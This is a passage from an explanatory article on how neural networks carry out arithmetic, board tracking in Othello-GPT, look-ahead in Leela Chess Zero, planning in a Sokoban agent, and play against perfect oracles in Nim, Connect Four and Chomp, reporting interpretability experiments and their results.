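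For 18 + 4, the group for period 5 must indicate 22, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and so lies at 144° on that circle. Each neuron pushes in its own fixed direction by an amount that depends on the two numbers, and the pushes add up to roughly the right angle, although no single neuron reliably points there. On questions about hours, one of these neurons combines a signal for starting times that are multiples of 5 with a signal for additions that leave a remainder of 1. On its own, it looks like a rule for particular cases, much like a lookup feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Llama's neurons can multiply two signals, so the restriction on simple neurons does not apply to them.

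Two of the 28 neurons deal with odd and even sums. When the researchers ablated only these two, probability moved from the right answer to its immediate neighbours, as we would expect from the table of leads if the T = 2 circle were missing.

This is strong evidence that, for addition in this model, the rule-following neurons and the circular representation of numbers are parts of one mechanism. "Bag" is also a slightly misleading word, since the neurons form coordinated groups. But Feucht and colleagues studied only addition in one model, and they probably missed neurons with long periods. To change the model's answers by moving numbers around the circles, they had to make the intervention ten times as strong as the original signal, so other parts of the model may counteract it. Nikankin and colleagues, who also studied multiplication and division, regard periodic features as only part of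 the mechanism. Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, also do not fit a description in terms of circles.

The models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested used something like the Clock algorithm but still got between 2% and 23% of two-digit sums wrong, so they were still using a heuristic. The small modular-addition networks, by contrast, combined several unreliable circles and were right on every input. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to do ordinary addition on multi-digit numbers and verified that its whole procedure was correct, even in rare cases. General models' errors therefore can't be due to a basic inability of transformers to learn addition.

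Almost all of these experiments concern answers that a model gives in a single pass. A model that writes out the digits and carries before its answer can use each written step in the next one, and a model with a calculator only has to enter the right numbers and copy the result. A model with an unreliable single-pass method can therefore be very good at arithmetic in practice. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its explanation for 36 + 59 after the answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce that answer, though the same steps might have helped if the model had written them first.

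### A board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a straight or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights that learned from lists of random legal moves, such as C3, C4, D5. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet its predictions are legal more than 99% of the time, and in one test its error rate was about 0.01%.

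Researchers first asked whether the network keeps track of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, summarize the answer. When Li and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty, the probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, whereas more complex probes did much better. Nanda and colleagues then changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes now reached over 99% accuracy from the end of the fourth layer. Editing the activations along the directions that the probes had found also changed which moves the network predicted. So the network has a readable board and uses it. (Whether such a board amounts to a coherent model of the game is a separate question, which later tests address.)

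But a network can have a correct board without computing it in the way a person would. In 2024, a team of researchers looked at how Othello-GPT arrives at its board and found rules that apply only to a few squares. One of them is:

If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved.

This is often right, because a move at A4 may have captured discs along that row. But the rule doesn't check who owns the discs, so it also applies when the move captured discs along a diagonal and left the row unchanged. It then pushes the network towards a wrong answer, which is only corrected in a later layer. The team saw the network's answers for many squares change back and forth between layers, as one would expect if it were adding up rules that are usually but not always right.

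The next step, from the board to the legal moves, looks more orderly. A move is legal if the square is empty and at least one line leading away from it has one or more opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. There are 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, with 15 to 18 for most squares. The team found 610 neurons that detected one or more of these patterns almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed patterns and false alarms. In layers 4 to 6, neurons that each dealt with a single move covered 75.2% of all patterns at this threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and including all neurons raised the coverage to 90.6%.

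Ablating a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of only 1.5%, so a neuron can evidently detect a pattern very well and still have little influence by itself. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability by an average of 15%, apparently because neurons there suppress moves that earlier layers have scored too highly.

Singh and colleagues extended this work by fitting a small decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activity. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the neurons that the trees described well with the trees' outputs, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed those neurons.

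They also tested groups of neurons. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal and ablated all the neurons for one of them. For squares outside the central 16, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions containing the ablated pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions containing the other. The drop was about ten times as common when the ablated pattern was present, but even then the move kept at least 1% of its original probability in 92.3% of positions.

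More than half of the neurons in layer 5 did not fit a small decision tree well, which is mild evidence against an account that consists only of rules in single neurons. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network must have other ways of predicting moves. They cite Maar (2025), which found circuits that track changes of ownership across many moves and do not take the form of local rules. The trees also allowed at most four questions in a row, so they would miss a neuron that follows a longer rule.

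### What eight layers allow

An ordinary Othello program updates the board after every move, which takes up to 60 sequential steps. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't do this. It also can't start from the finished board after the previous move, because each layer can read only what earlier layers computed for previous moves. If the network finishes each board in layer 5, layer 6 is the first layer that can read the finished previous board, but the current board should already be complete by then. The network therefore has to work from partly finished boards, and rules that are probably right may be close to the best it can do.

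The argument is informal and does not rule out a cleverer exact method. It fits a result by Hazineh and colleagues, whom Singh and colleagues cite. They found that even a one-layer transformer, which cannot update a board move by move, develops a linearly readable board, though a weaker one than deeper networks have.

The argument applies less well to the legal-move step, which doesn't depend on a long sequence of earlier boards. All 1,036 patterns follow from one short rule, applied to every square, direction and length of line. A program that checked them all at once could use a separate detector for each pattern. It would look like a large collection of unrelated local rules even though it was exact. The pattern neurons may be an incomplete version of such a program. The A4 rule is different because it leaves out a condition that the correct rule needs, and adding similar rules for other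 squares wouldn't supply it.

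## Interventions on networks that plan: chess and Sokoban

Othello-GPT only has to predict which moves are legal, which doesn't require working out where a move leads. Looking further ahead is more useful to a network trained to win. Researchers have found evidence that two such networks look ahead: the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine in the style of AlphaZero, and a small recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Both represent future moves internally and use them to choose the present one. But a network can contain this computation and still play a move that doesn't follow from it, and in chess this happens in thousands of known positions.

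### Choosing positions that call for look-ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied Leela's policy network without tree search, so each move came from a single pass through the transformer's 15 layers. Each of the 64 squares is one input position, and a move's logit depends only on the final activations of the squares the piece leaves and lands on. The researchers guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

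A network can often find a strong chess move without look-ahead by recognizing a familiar shape, such as a knight that can attack two pieces at once. Jenner and colleagues therefore started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line, and discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that the full network got wrong, since it might not represent the best line in those puzzles. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third in the line, counting both players' moves.

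The filter excludes only heuristics that the weaker network has also learned, and a stronger network may have learned more of them. The filter also favours puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. These make up 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering.

### Signs of future moves inside the network

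The researchers also used the weaker network to choose corrupted positions for activation patching. They made small random changes to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the corrupted position into the original one, one square and one layer at a time.

In early layers, the altered square mattered most, and in late layers the landing square of the first move did. In the layers between, the landing square of the third move (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to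 37%.

One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Its attention pattern has 4,096 entries, one for each ordered pair of squares. When Jenner and colleagues zeroed only the entry for attention from the first landing square to the third, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

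They also found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook, and evidence that the network uses these heads to compute what a piece could do after the third move. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead (the third move in the line) with 92% accuracy.

Sophisticated pattern recognition could also explain some of this evidence. A learned checkmate pattern that includes a rook reaching h4 would make h4 important too, and the probe can't rule this out. The attention result is harder to explain this way, because it involves a specific route from the square of a future move to the square of the present one. But cutting this route had a large effect in only a minority of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues call their findings an existence proof and do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

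### Further ahead, but not in every kind of position

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer lines. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of five-move puzzle. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy, but higher than on an untrained network. The count includes both players' moves, so "seven moves ahead" means as far as the player's own fourth move, and the evidence at that distance is weak. The head in layer 12 was also important for the fifth and seventh moves, so the network may reuse one mechanism at several distances.

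Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found that the mechanism depends heavily on this pattern. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move and the third move landed elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. The fifth move's landing square mattered a lot when the third and fourth moves landed on the same square, but hardly at all when the fourth and fifth did. Some heads also behaved differently depending on whether the line ended in checkmate.

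A hand-written search would follow all these lines in the same way. Leela's look-ahead may be partly specialized for exchanges and sacrifices, but patching can also miss a computation spread over many heads.

Cruz also studied 609 puzzles to see whether the network considers alternatives. When he corrupted the squares that mattered for one of two move sequences, the network often switched to the other, as one would expect if it had represented both.

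### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined what happens to a solution after the network has found it. They used a version of the logit lens that skips the later layers but keeps the rescaling steps between them. In a tournament between these shortened networks, playing strength rose steadily with depth.

In the following puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. Every other move leaves Black losing. The table gives the tournament rating of each shortened network and the probability it assigns to two of Black's moves. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

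| Network read out after | Tournament rating | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen retreats to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 351 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 66.5% | 0.01% |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 | 59.3% | 0.04% |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The last two layers add about 900 rating points, yet in this position they replace a forced win with a losing retreat.

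Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They also required that the network could finish the winning line, meaning that it gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. Using the filters of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. These figures come from a selection of hard puzzles, so they don't show how often the network forgets correct moves in ordinary games.

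In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice. The filter selects for sacrifices, so 10,000 unfiltered puzzles give a fairer comparison. Among these, 57% of the forgotten puzzles and 26% of the solved ones involved a sacrifice. The correct first move in the 8,648 forgotten puzzles was usually a check (76.9%) or a capture (77.9%), and many were both. In 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. The winning line ended in checkmate in 45.6% of the puzzles, and about half of these were mates in two.

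### Does the look-ahead still run?

An intermediate layer can also pick the right move without look-ahead. Leela's early layers strongly favour captures, and in the puzzle above the winning capture already had a probability of 46% after layer 0. If a rule favouring captures happened to produce the correct move and later layers dropped it, they would not have overridden an algorithm's result. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles.

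The results resembled those for solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's landing square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. They found it in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test. Zeroing the single attention entry in layer 12 lowered the correct move's probability in the example from 5.8% to 1.0%.

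To test whether the intermediate solution depends on look-ahead, the researchers selected 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. When they zeroed the layer-12 entry, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed the head's other 4,095 entries instead. The share rose to 44.4% when they zeroed both the layer-12 entry and a similar entry in layer 13, which partly serves as a backup.

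These are lower bounds because the information can travel by other routes. There is good evidence that look-ahead still runs in most forgotten puzzles. It is less certain that look-ahead produced the discarded solution in each of them, because the solution remained after both cuts in more than half of the 2,068 puzzles.

### A preference for safe play

The network often loses the correct move in its final steps. In 43.7% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after layer 13, and in 63.4% it ranked first after the last attention step, when only the final feedforward block remained.

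Since the network tended to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. They measured it with formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose programmers wrote separate scores for features such as king safety and threats. For each layer they calculated

preference for a feature = sum over legal moves of (probability of the move × change in the feature's score)

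For example, if one move has a probability of 25% and improves king safety by 40 points, and the only other move worsens it by 20 points, the preference is 0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 20 = −5. On 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats, and put less weight on attacking.

To intervene on this preference, the researchers calculated which change in the activations would make the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, averaged it over ordinary positions, and pushed the activations in the opposite direction on all 64 squares. This worked best at layer 13, just before the final layer, where it raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4% on puzzles that the researchers had not used to choose the strength of the push. Pushing in random directions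 helped much less. With one fixed setting, the network newly solved 519 of the 10,000 puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles from the larger collection, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting.

This is strong evidence that the preference contributes to the forgetting. But with the intervention, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, so the intervention does more than undo the forgetting. Making forcing moves more likely would help on puzzles anyway, because the right answer is often a check or a sacrifice.

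Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how well each of 31 features separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Features that separated these move types better also tended to work better for steering, but three of the four safety features worked better than expected from this relationship. When the researchers steered at layer 2, about three quarters of the improvement on recovered puzzles still arose in the final layer, which fits the idea of a weakened override.

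The researchers say they do not know how the network's weights implement the preference, and that Stockfish's formulas are only a stand-in for whatever features Leela uses. They saw forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one. They also say they can't tell from their experiments whether the override comes from chess, from this type of transformer or from something more general.

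### Is the training target to blame?

Leela's policy network is trained to predict the share of visits that a tree search gives to each move in a position, not on puzzle solutions. If the search had visited the quiet moves most, the network would only have been matching its training targets by favoring them.

To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle, using the search's original training settings. The correct move received 93.1% of visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the training target would have been the winning move, but the researchers think most of them never did.

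The training loss shows why the last layer could still be worth having. The researchers compared the full network's predictions with those read out one layer earlier:

| Puzzles | Loss after layer 13 | Loss after the final layer | Effect of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 1.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 lower |
| Forgotten | 1.72 | 2.22 | 0.51 higher |

Because the two effects are almost equal in size, the final layer lowers the average loss as long as positions of the first kind are more common than positions of the second. They are more common even in this collection of hard puzzles, and probably by a much wider margin in ordinary games. The earlier argument about rare mistakes therefore applies here too, although the network already contains a procedure that handles many of the rare cases.

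### What tree search repairs

The complete Leela engine solves almost all forgotten puzzles if it can explore enough positions. Sandmann and colleagues also tested a version of the engine that takes its move probabilities from layer 13 instead of the final layer. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which each engine plays the correct first move.

| Positions explored | Final layer | Layer 13 |
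|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The search chooses which move to explore next by adding a bonus to the move's average value so far:

bonus = c × (policy probability) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here c is a setting that grows slowly with the number of visits. Suppose the search has made 100 visits, 60 of them to a move with a probability of 37%. That move's bonus is about 0.06c. An unvisited move with a probability of 6% has a bonus of 0.6c, so the search will probably try it soon. The search would have tried it earlier if its probability had been higher.

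Once the search tries the correct move, the value network usually recognizes that the resulting position is good. On forgotten puzzles, it gives the player an average winning chance of only 21.6% before the move, but 75.6% after it. It rates the position after the correct move above the position after the network's own choice in 97.0% of cases. Search can therefore correct the policy network because the two parts make different mistakes. In the few cases where even the training search missed the solution, the value network had mostly rated the winning position as lost. (Whether search makes an agent safe to rely on in general is a question for a later section.)

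On solved puzzles, the final layer helps only when the search is very small. The layer-13 engine got 76.7% of them right when it searched one position and 98.6% when it searched eight.

### A Sokoban network that learned to plan

Researchers understand only fragments of Leela's look-ahead, but they have described a planning procedure in much more detail in a smaller network that plays Sokoban. In this game, an agent pushes boxes across a grid onto target squares. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

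Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design in 2019. Its three layers run three times before every action, and the activations carry over to the next action, so the network can continue a computation for as long as the game lasts. It learned by trial and error from rewards, without being given a search procedure or a model of the game. The rewards were 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for removing one and −0.1 for every step.

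Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained such a network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid including the outer walls. They then trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

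To find out whether the network uses this plan, the researchers changed the activations so that the probe indicated another direction. The agent's behaviour changed accordingly in 49.3% of cases. The intervention seemed to fail when following the new direction would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate was 82.5%. A probe for the agent's own movements also made fairly good predictions, but changing the activations along that probe's directions redirected the agent in only 7.1% of cases.

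Bush and colleagues (2025) found a similar plan at about the same time, using small hand-made levels. They suggested, based on how the plan developed, that the network searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Later work on the weights supported this.

### How the network builds and prunes a plan

Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a map with one number for every square of the grid. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 record planned movements. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right, so the plan can be read from the channels without a probe.

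The researchers tested these "path channels" by erasing the information the channels carried over from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute it from the current board. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. When the researchers wrote a different direction into the box channels, the agent followed it in 86.3% of cases.

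The network builds its plan roughly as follows:

1. **Starting points.** Weights that detect boxes, targets and the agent activate the path channels on nearby squares.
2. **Extension.** Other weights copy this activity to the next square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Weights for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so the network tries straight lines first.
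3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same weights that extend a path also carry this negative activity back along it, which erases the last part and lets an alternative grow.
4. **Selection.** If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The suppression applies only to channels for about the next ten steps. Separate long-term channels hold later moves, so the network can plan to push one box rightward across a square and later push another box down across the same square. After the first push, the network transfers the second to the short-term channels.

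In one 20 × 20 level, the path growing backwards from the target first went straight up from a junction, turned right and ran into a wall. Negative activity then spread back from the wall, this path weakened, and a different route from the junction connected with the path from the box. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and planned a path through the wall.

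The researchers repeated this intervention on 512 levels, in cases where part of a plan had faded next to a square with negative activity. It prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the difference to the other uses of negative activity in short-term channels, including competition between directions.

When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights through which the two directions suppress each other, both plans stayed active in a level with two equally good routes. They also found path channels, extension weights and, in most cases, the same pattern of suppression in four more networks trained from different starting weights.

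The plan influences the agent more directly than look-ahead influences Leela's output. Dedicated channels pick out the next action from the plan and pass it to the output. Changing the last set of these channels changed the action in 99.7% of cases.

### Gaining time to think

The agent can still fail by acting before its plan is ready. When researchers held the game still for six steps at the start, the agent solved 4.7% more levels, and its plan became longer and more accurate during those steps. On the levels it solved only with this extra time, the agent otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

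Even without intervention, the agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. The plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. The researchers trained a version that could also stand still for a slightly smaller penalty. It spent more of its idle time standing still, but its total idle time stayed the same. This suggests that the agent walks in circles to gain computing time, not because the movement itself is useful.

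### Levels larger than those in training

The part of the network that turns the plan into an action works only for a 10 × 10 grid. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe that works on grids of any size. The network then solved some much larger levels, including one of 13 × 17 squares, so it had learned more than a collection of 10 × 10 patterns.

But the procedure fails on large levels. On a scalable zigzag level, the network succeeded up to 15 × 15 and failed on anything larger. It solved the level with the misleading junction at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30. It failed because activity in the path channels faded as a path grew longer. In training, boxes and targets were never far apart, so the weights only had to be strong enough for short distances.

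In the later study, Taufeeque and colleagues repaired some of these failures by multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25 and the junction level up to 40 × 40. This is good evidence for their explanation, since the repair followed from it. When they used a factor of 1.4, the plan on a 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere changed chaotically. The network learned a procedure that is general in form, but with weights suited to the training distribution.

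### How this differs from textbook search

A textbook search algorithm such as A* keeps a list of possible future states, uses the rules of the game to generate new ones, and selects which to explore next. It then compares the results by a measure of value, such as path length. The Sokoban network has counterparts to some of these elements. Its extension weights encode part of the rules, namely where a pushed box will end up, and the strength of a path acts as a rough value.

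The network represents pieces of many paths on the current board and updates them all at once, rather than storing a series of future boards. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search by comparing complete plans, because they could not find a stored value for each plan and the benefit of extra thinking time was unrelated to how many states A* had to explore. The later discovery of competing paths weakens this conclusion, although the competition is between directions on individual squares rather than between finished plans.

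The network also has no measure of path length. It takes whichever route connects first, a heuristic that usually finds the shortest path because the routes start growing at the same time and at a limited speed. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when each had two squares missing, but the shorter one when the longer route had three missing and the shorter had two.

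The researchers argue that the network is a real example of a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They note that its internal value differs from the training reward, which penalizes every step. This difference is measurable, but whether a race between paths counts as optimization depends on the definition.

Much of the network's behaviour remains unexplained. Twenty-one channels have no clear meaning. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which can save steps. The researchers do not know how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent's starting position by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make the network choose a different plan, even when the change does not affect which plan is better.

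## Agents compared with perfect play in solved games

Sandmann and colleagues could tell when Leela had lost a correct move because each puzzle came with a known solution. Most chess positions have no known solution, so nobody can count all of a chess program's mistakes. In a solved game, researchers can check every move an agent makes against an oracle, including moves in games it won.

### The XOR rule for Nim

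A Nim player may take any number of objects from a single heap on each turn, and whoever takes the last object wins. To find the best move, write the heap sizes in binary and take their XOR, which has a 1 in every column that contains an odd number of 1s:

| Heap | Binary |
|---|---|
| 3 | 011 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 101 |
| XOR | 010 = 2 |

A player wins at Nim by leaving heaps with an XOR of 0 after every move. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 have an XOR of 2, so the player has to replace one heap by its own XOR with 2. That would change 3 to 1, 4 to 6 or 5 to 7. Heaps can't grow, so the only winning move is to take two from the heap of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5 with an XOR of 0.

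The opponent's next move changes exactly one heap, so at least one column becomes odd. There is then always a move that makes every column even again, which returns the XOR to 0. The empty board also has an XOR of 0, so the player who keeps restoring 0 takes the last object.

A network can implement the optimal rule for Nim exactly. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a language model write every weight of ten game-playing networks without training them, and the Nim network played perfectly. Agents that learn Nim by playing it do much worse.

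### Learning Nim by self-play

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 objects, then on versions with an extra heap of 11 and another of 13. The agent's search ran 50 to 100 simulations per move.

An agent can be a champion, which gets the best possible result from the usual starting position, without being an expert, which finds the best move in every position that can arise. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of two and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking the whole heap of two. After that, every move removes one object whatever the players choose, so a champion needs to know only the first move. An expert must also handle positions such as a heap of two with 57 heaps of one. The right move there depends on whether the number of heaps of one is odd, and networks have trouble learning this parity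 problem from examples.

Zhou and Riis's champion measure rated each agent by its results against its own earlier versions. The rating rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, it levelled off after about 420 rounds of training. To measure expertise, they compared the policy network's first choice with the XOR rule, and checked whether the value network gave positive scores to won positions and negative scores to lost ones.

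| Heaps | Possible positions | Policy network's first choice | Value network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | Much better than random | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Smaller advantage | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | Almost the same as random | About 50% |

The value figures are hard to interpret. Zhou and Riis treat 50% as chance, but the player to move is in a losing position in only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions. A network that predicted a win for every position would therefore score 90% on these, and about 94% on all seven-heap positions. The five-heap score may reflect very little knowledge of the game. The policy figures don't have this problem because Zhou and Riis compared them with a random player.

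Tree search compensated for the networks' errors in some positions but not in others. The table gives the share of the search that went to a winning move.

| Heaps | Winning move | 1,024 simulations | 65,536 | 4.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 5, 9 | Take 7 from the heap of 9 | 0.09% | 0.0015% | 0.0002% |
| 1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10 | Take the heap of 10 | 0.29% | 53.7% | 99.1% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | Take 11 from the heap of 13 | 1.07% | 1.61% | 0.65% |

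In the five-heap position, the policy network assigned 97.4% probability to taking eight objects, a losing move. The search tried the winning move about once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in four million. The whole five-heap game has only 3,840 positions, so a simple program could have solved it by examining each position once. In the seven-heap starting position, the policy network gave all 49 moves about the same probability and the value network rated every outcome as roughly even, so neither network guided the search.

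Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to test whether the networks caused the errors. When they replaced the five-heap networks with lookup tables, the policy's accuracy roughly doubled, to 80%. They also gave each player separate heaps, so that the best plan was to take one object at a time. The agent learned this within ten rounds. Both results fit the idea that parity is the obstacle, but neither is conclusive. The value table did no better than the value network, and the modified game is much easier in general, since the same kind of move is right in every position.

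According to *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024), a network can avoid much of the difficulty of learning Nim if it sees the previous board as well as the current one. Suppose a player leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, whose XOR is 0, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 2. The XOR of the new board is 7, which the player can calculate from the old and new sizes of the changed heap alone. Reducing the 4 to 3 then returns the XOR to 0. In an experiment with 20 heaps and a million training examples, a network that saw both boards learned to return the XOR to 0, while one that saw only the current board had low accuracy. The method works only if the previous XOR was 0, so it could produce a network that wins from the starting position but can't find the best move in every position.

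### Connect Four and Chomp

Perfect play means choosing a best move in every legal position, which is a stricter standard than beating good opponents. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, measured the gap between strong and perfect play in two other games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to get four in a row. The first player can force a win by starting in the centre. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square from a rectangular grid and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left corner loses.

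The Chomp oracle generalizes the XOR rule. It assigns each position a Grundy number, the smallest whole number (starting from 0) not assigned to any position reachable in one move. A player who moves to a position with Grundy number 0 can force a win. In Nim, the Grundy number is the XOR of the heap sizes.

On square Chomp boards, the standard AlphaZero agent made no mistakes in the sample games that Kong and colleagues published. It first took the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which left one row and one column of equal length. It then answered each of its opponent's moves in the row with the same move in the column, and vice versa. This strategy is correct, but the agent was playing against itself and its opponent only ever removed one square at a time, so the games hardly tested whether it would copy larger moves.

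On slightly rectangular boards, where copying no longer works, the agent went wrong on its first move in every game. Kong and colleagues then trained another version with an extra term in the loss:

total loss = policy loss + value loss + λ × (loss on the oracle's best moves)

The new term rewards the policy network for giving high probability to moves that are best according to the oracle, and λ sets the term's weight. The search and the value network's targets stayed the same. The researchers tested each agent in 60 games against itself and on positions reached by random moves.

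| Game | Training | Correct moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Correct in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With oracle | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp 9 × 10 | Standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9 × 10 | With oracle | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10 × 11 | Standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
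| Chomp 10 × 11 | With oracle | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

Oracle supervision nearly closed the gap to perfect play in Chomp but only narrowed it in Connect Four, where the first mistake came after about five moves on average instead of one. Kong and colleagues suggest that Chomp gives a clearer signal because the player only has to reach Grundy number 0, and that good moves often simplify the board. Showing the network the last three boards, as Riis recommends for Nim, did not help in Chomp. A Chomp move can remove a whole region, so comparing two boards does not reduce the problem to a small calculation.

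On the 10 × 11 board, the supervised agent played perfectly from the starting position but missed 6 of 35 random positions, so it was closer to a champion than an expert. The opposite happened on the 9 × 10 board. Random moves tend to remove much of a Chomp board quickly, so the random positions on that board may have been easier than those near the start.

Kong and colleagues call their standard agents strong but report no matches against people or other programs. They trained each agent on only 7,000 games of Chomp or 14,000 of Connect Four, so the results don't show how close to perfect play the agents would have come with longer training.

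### Why the agents leave the winning line

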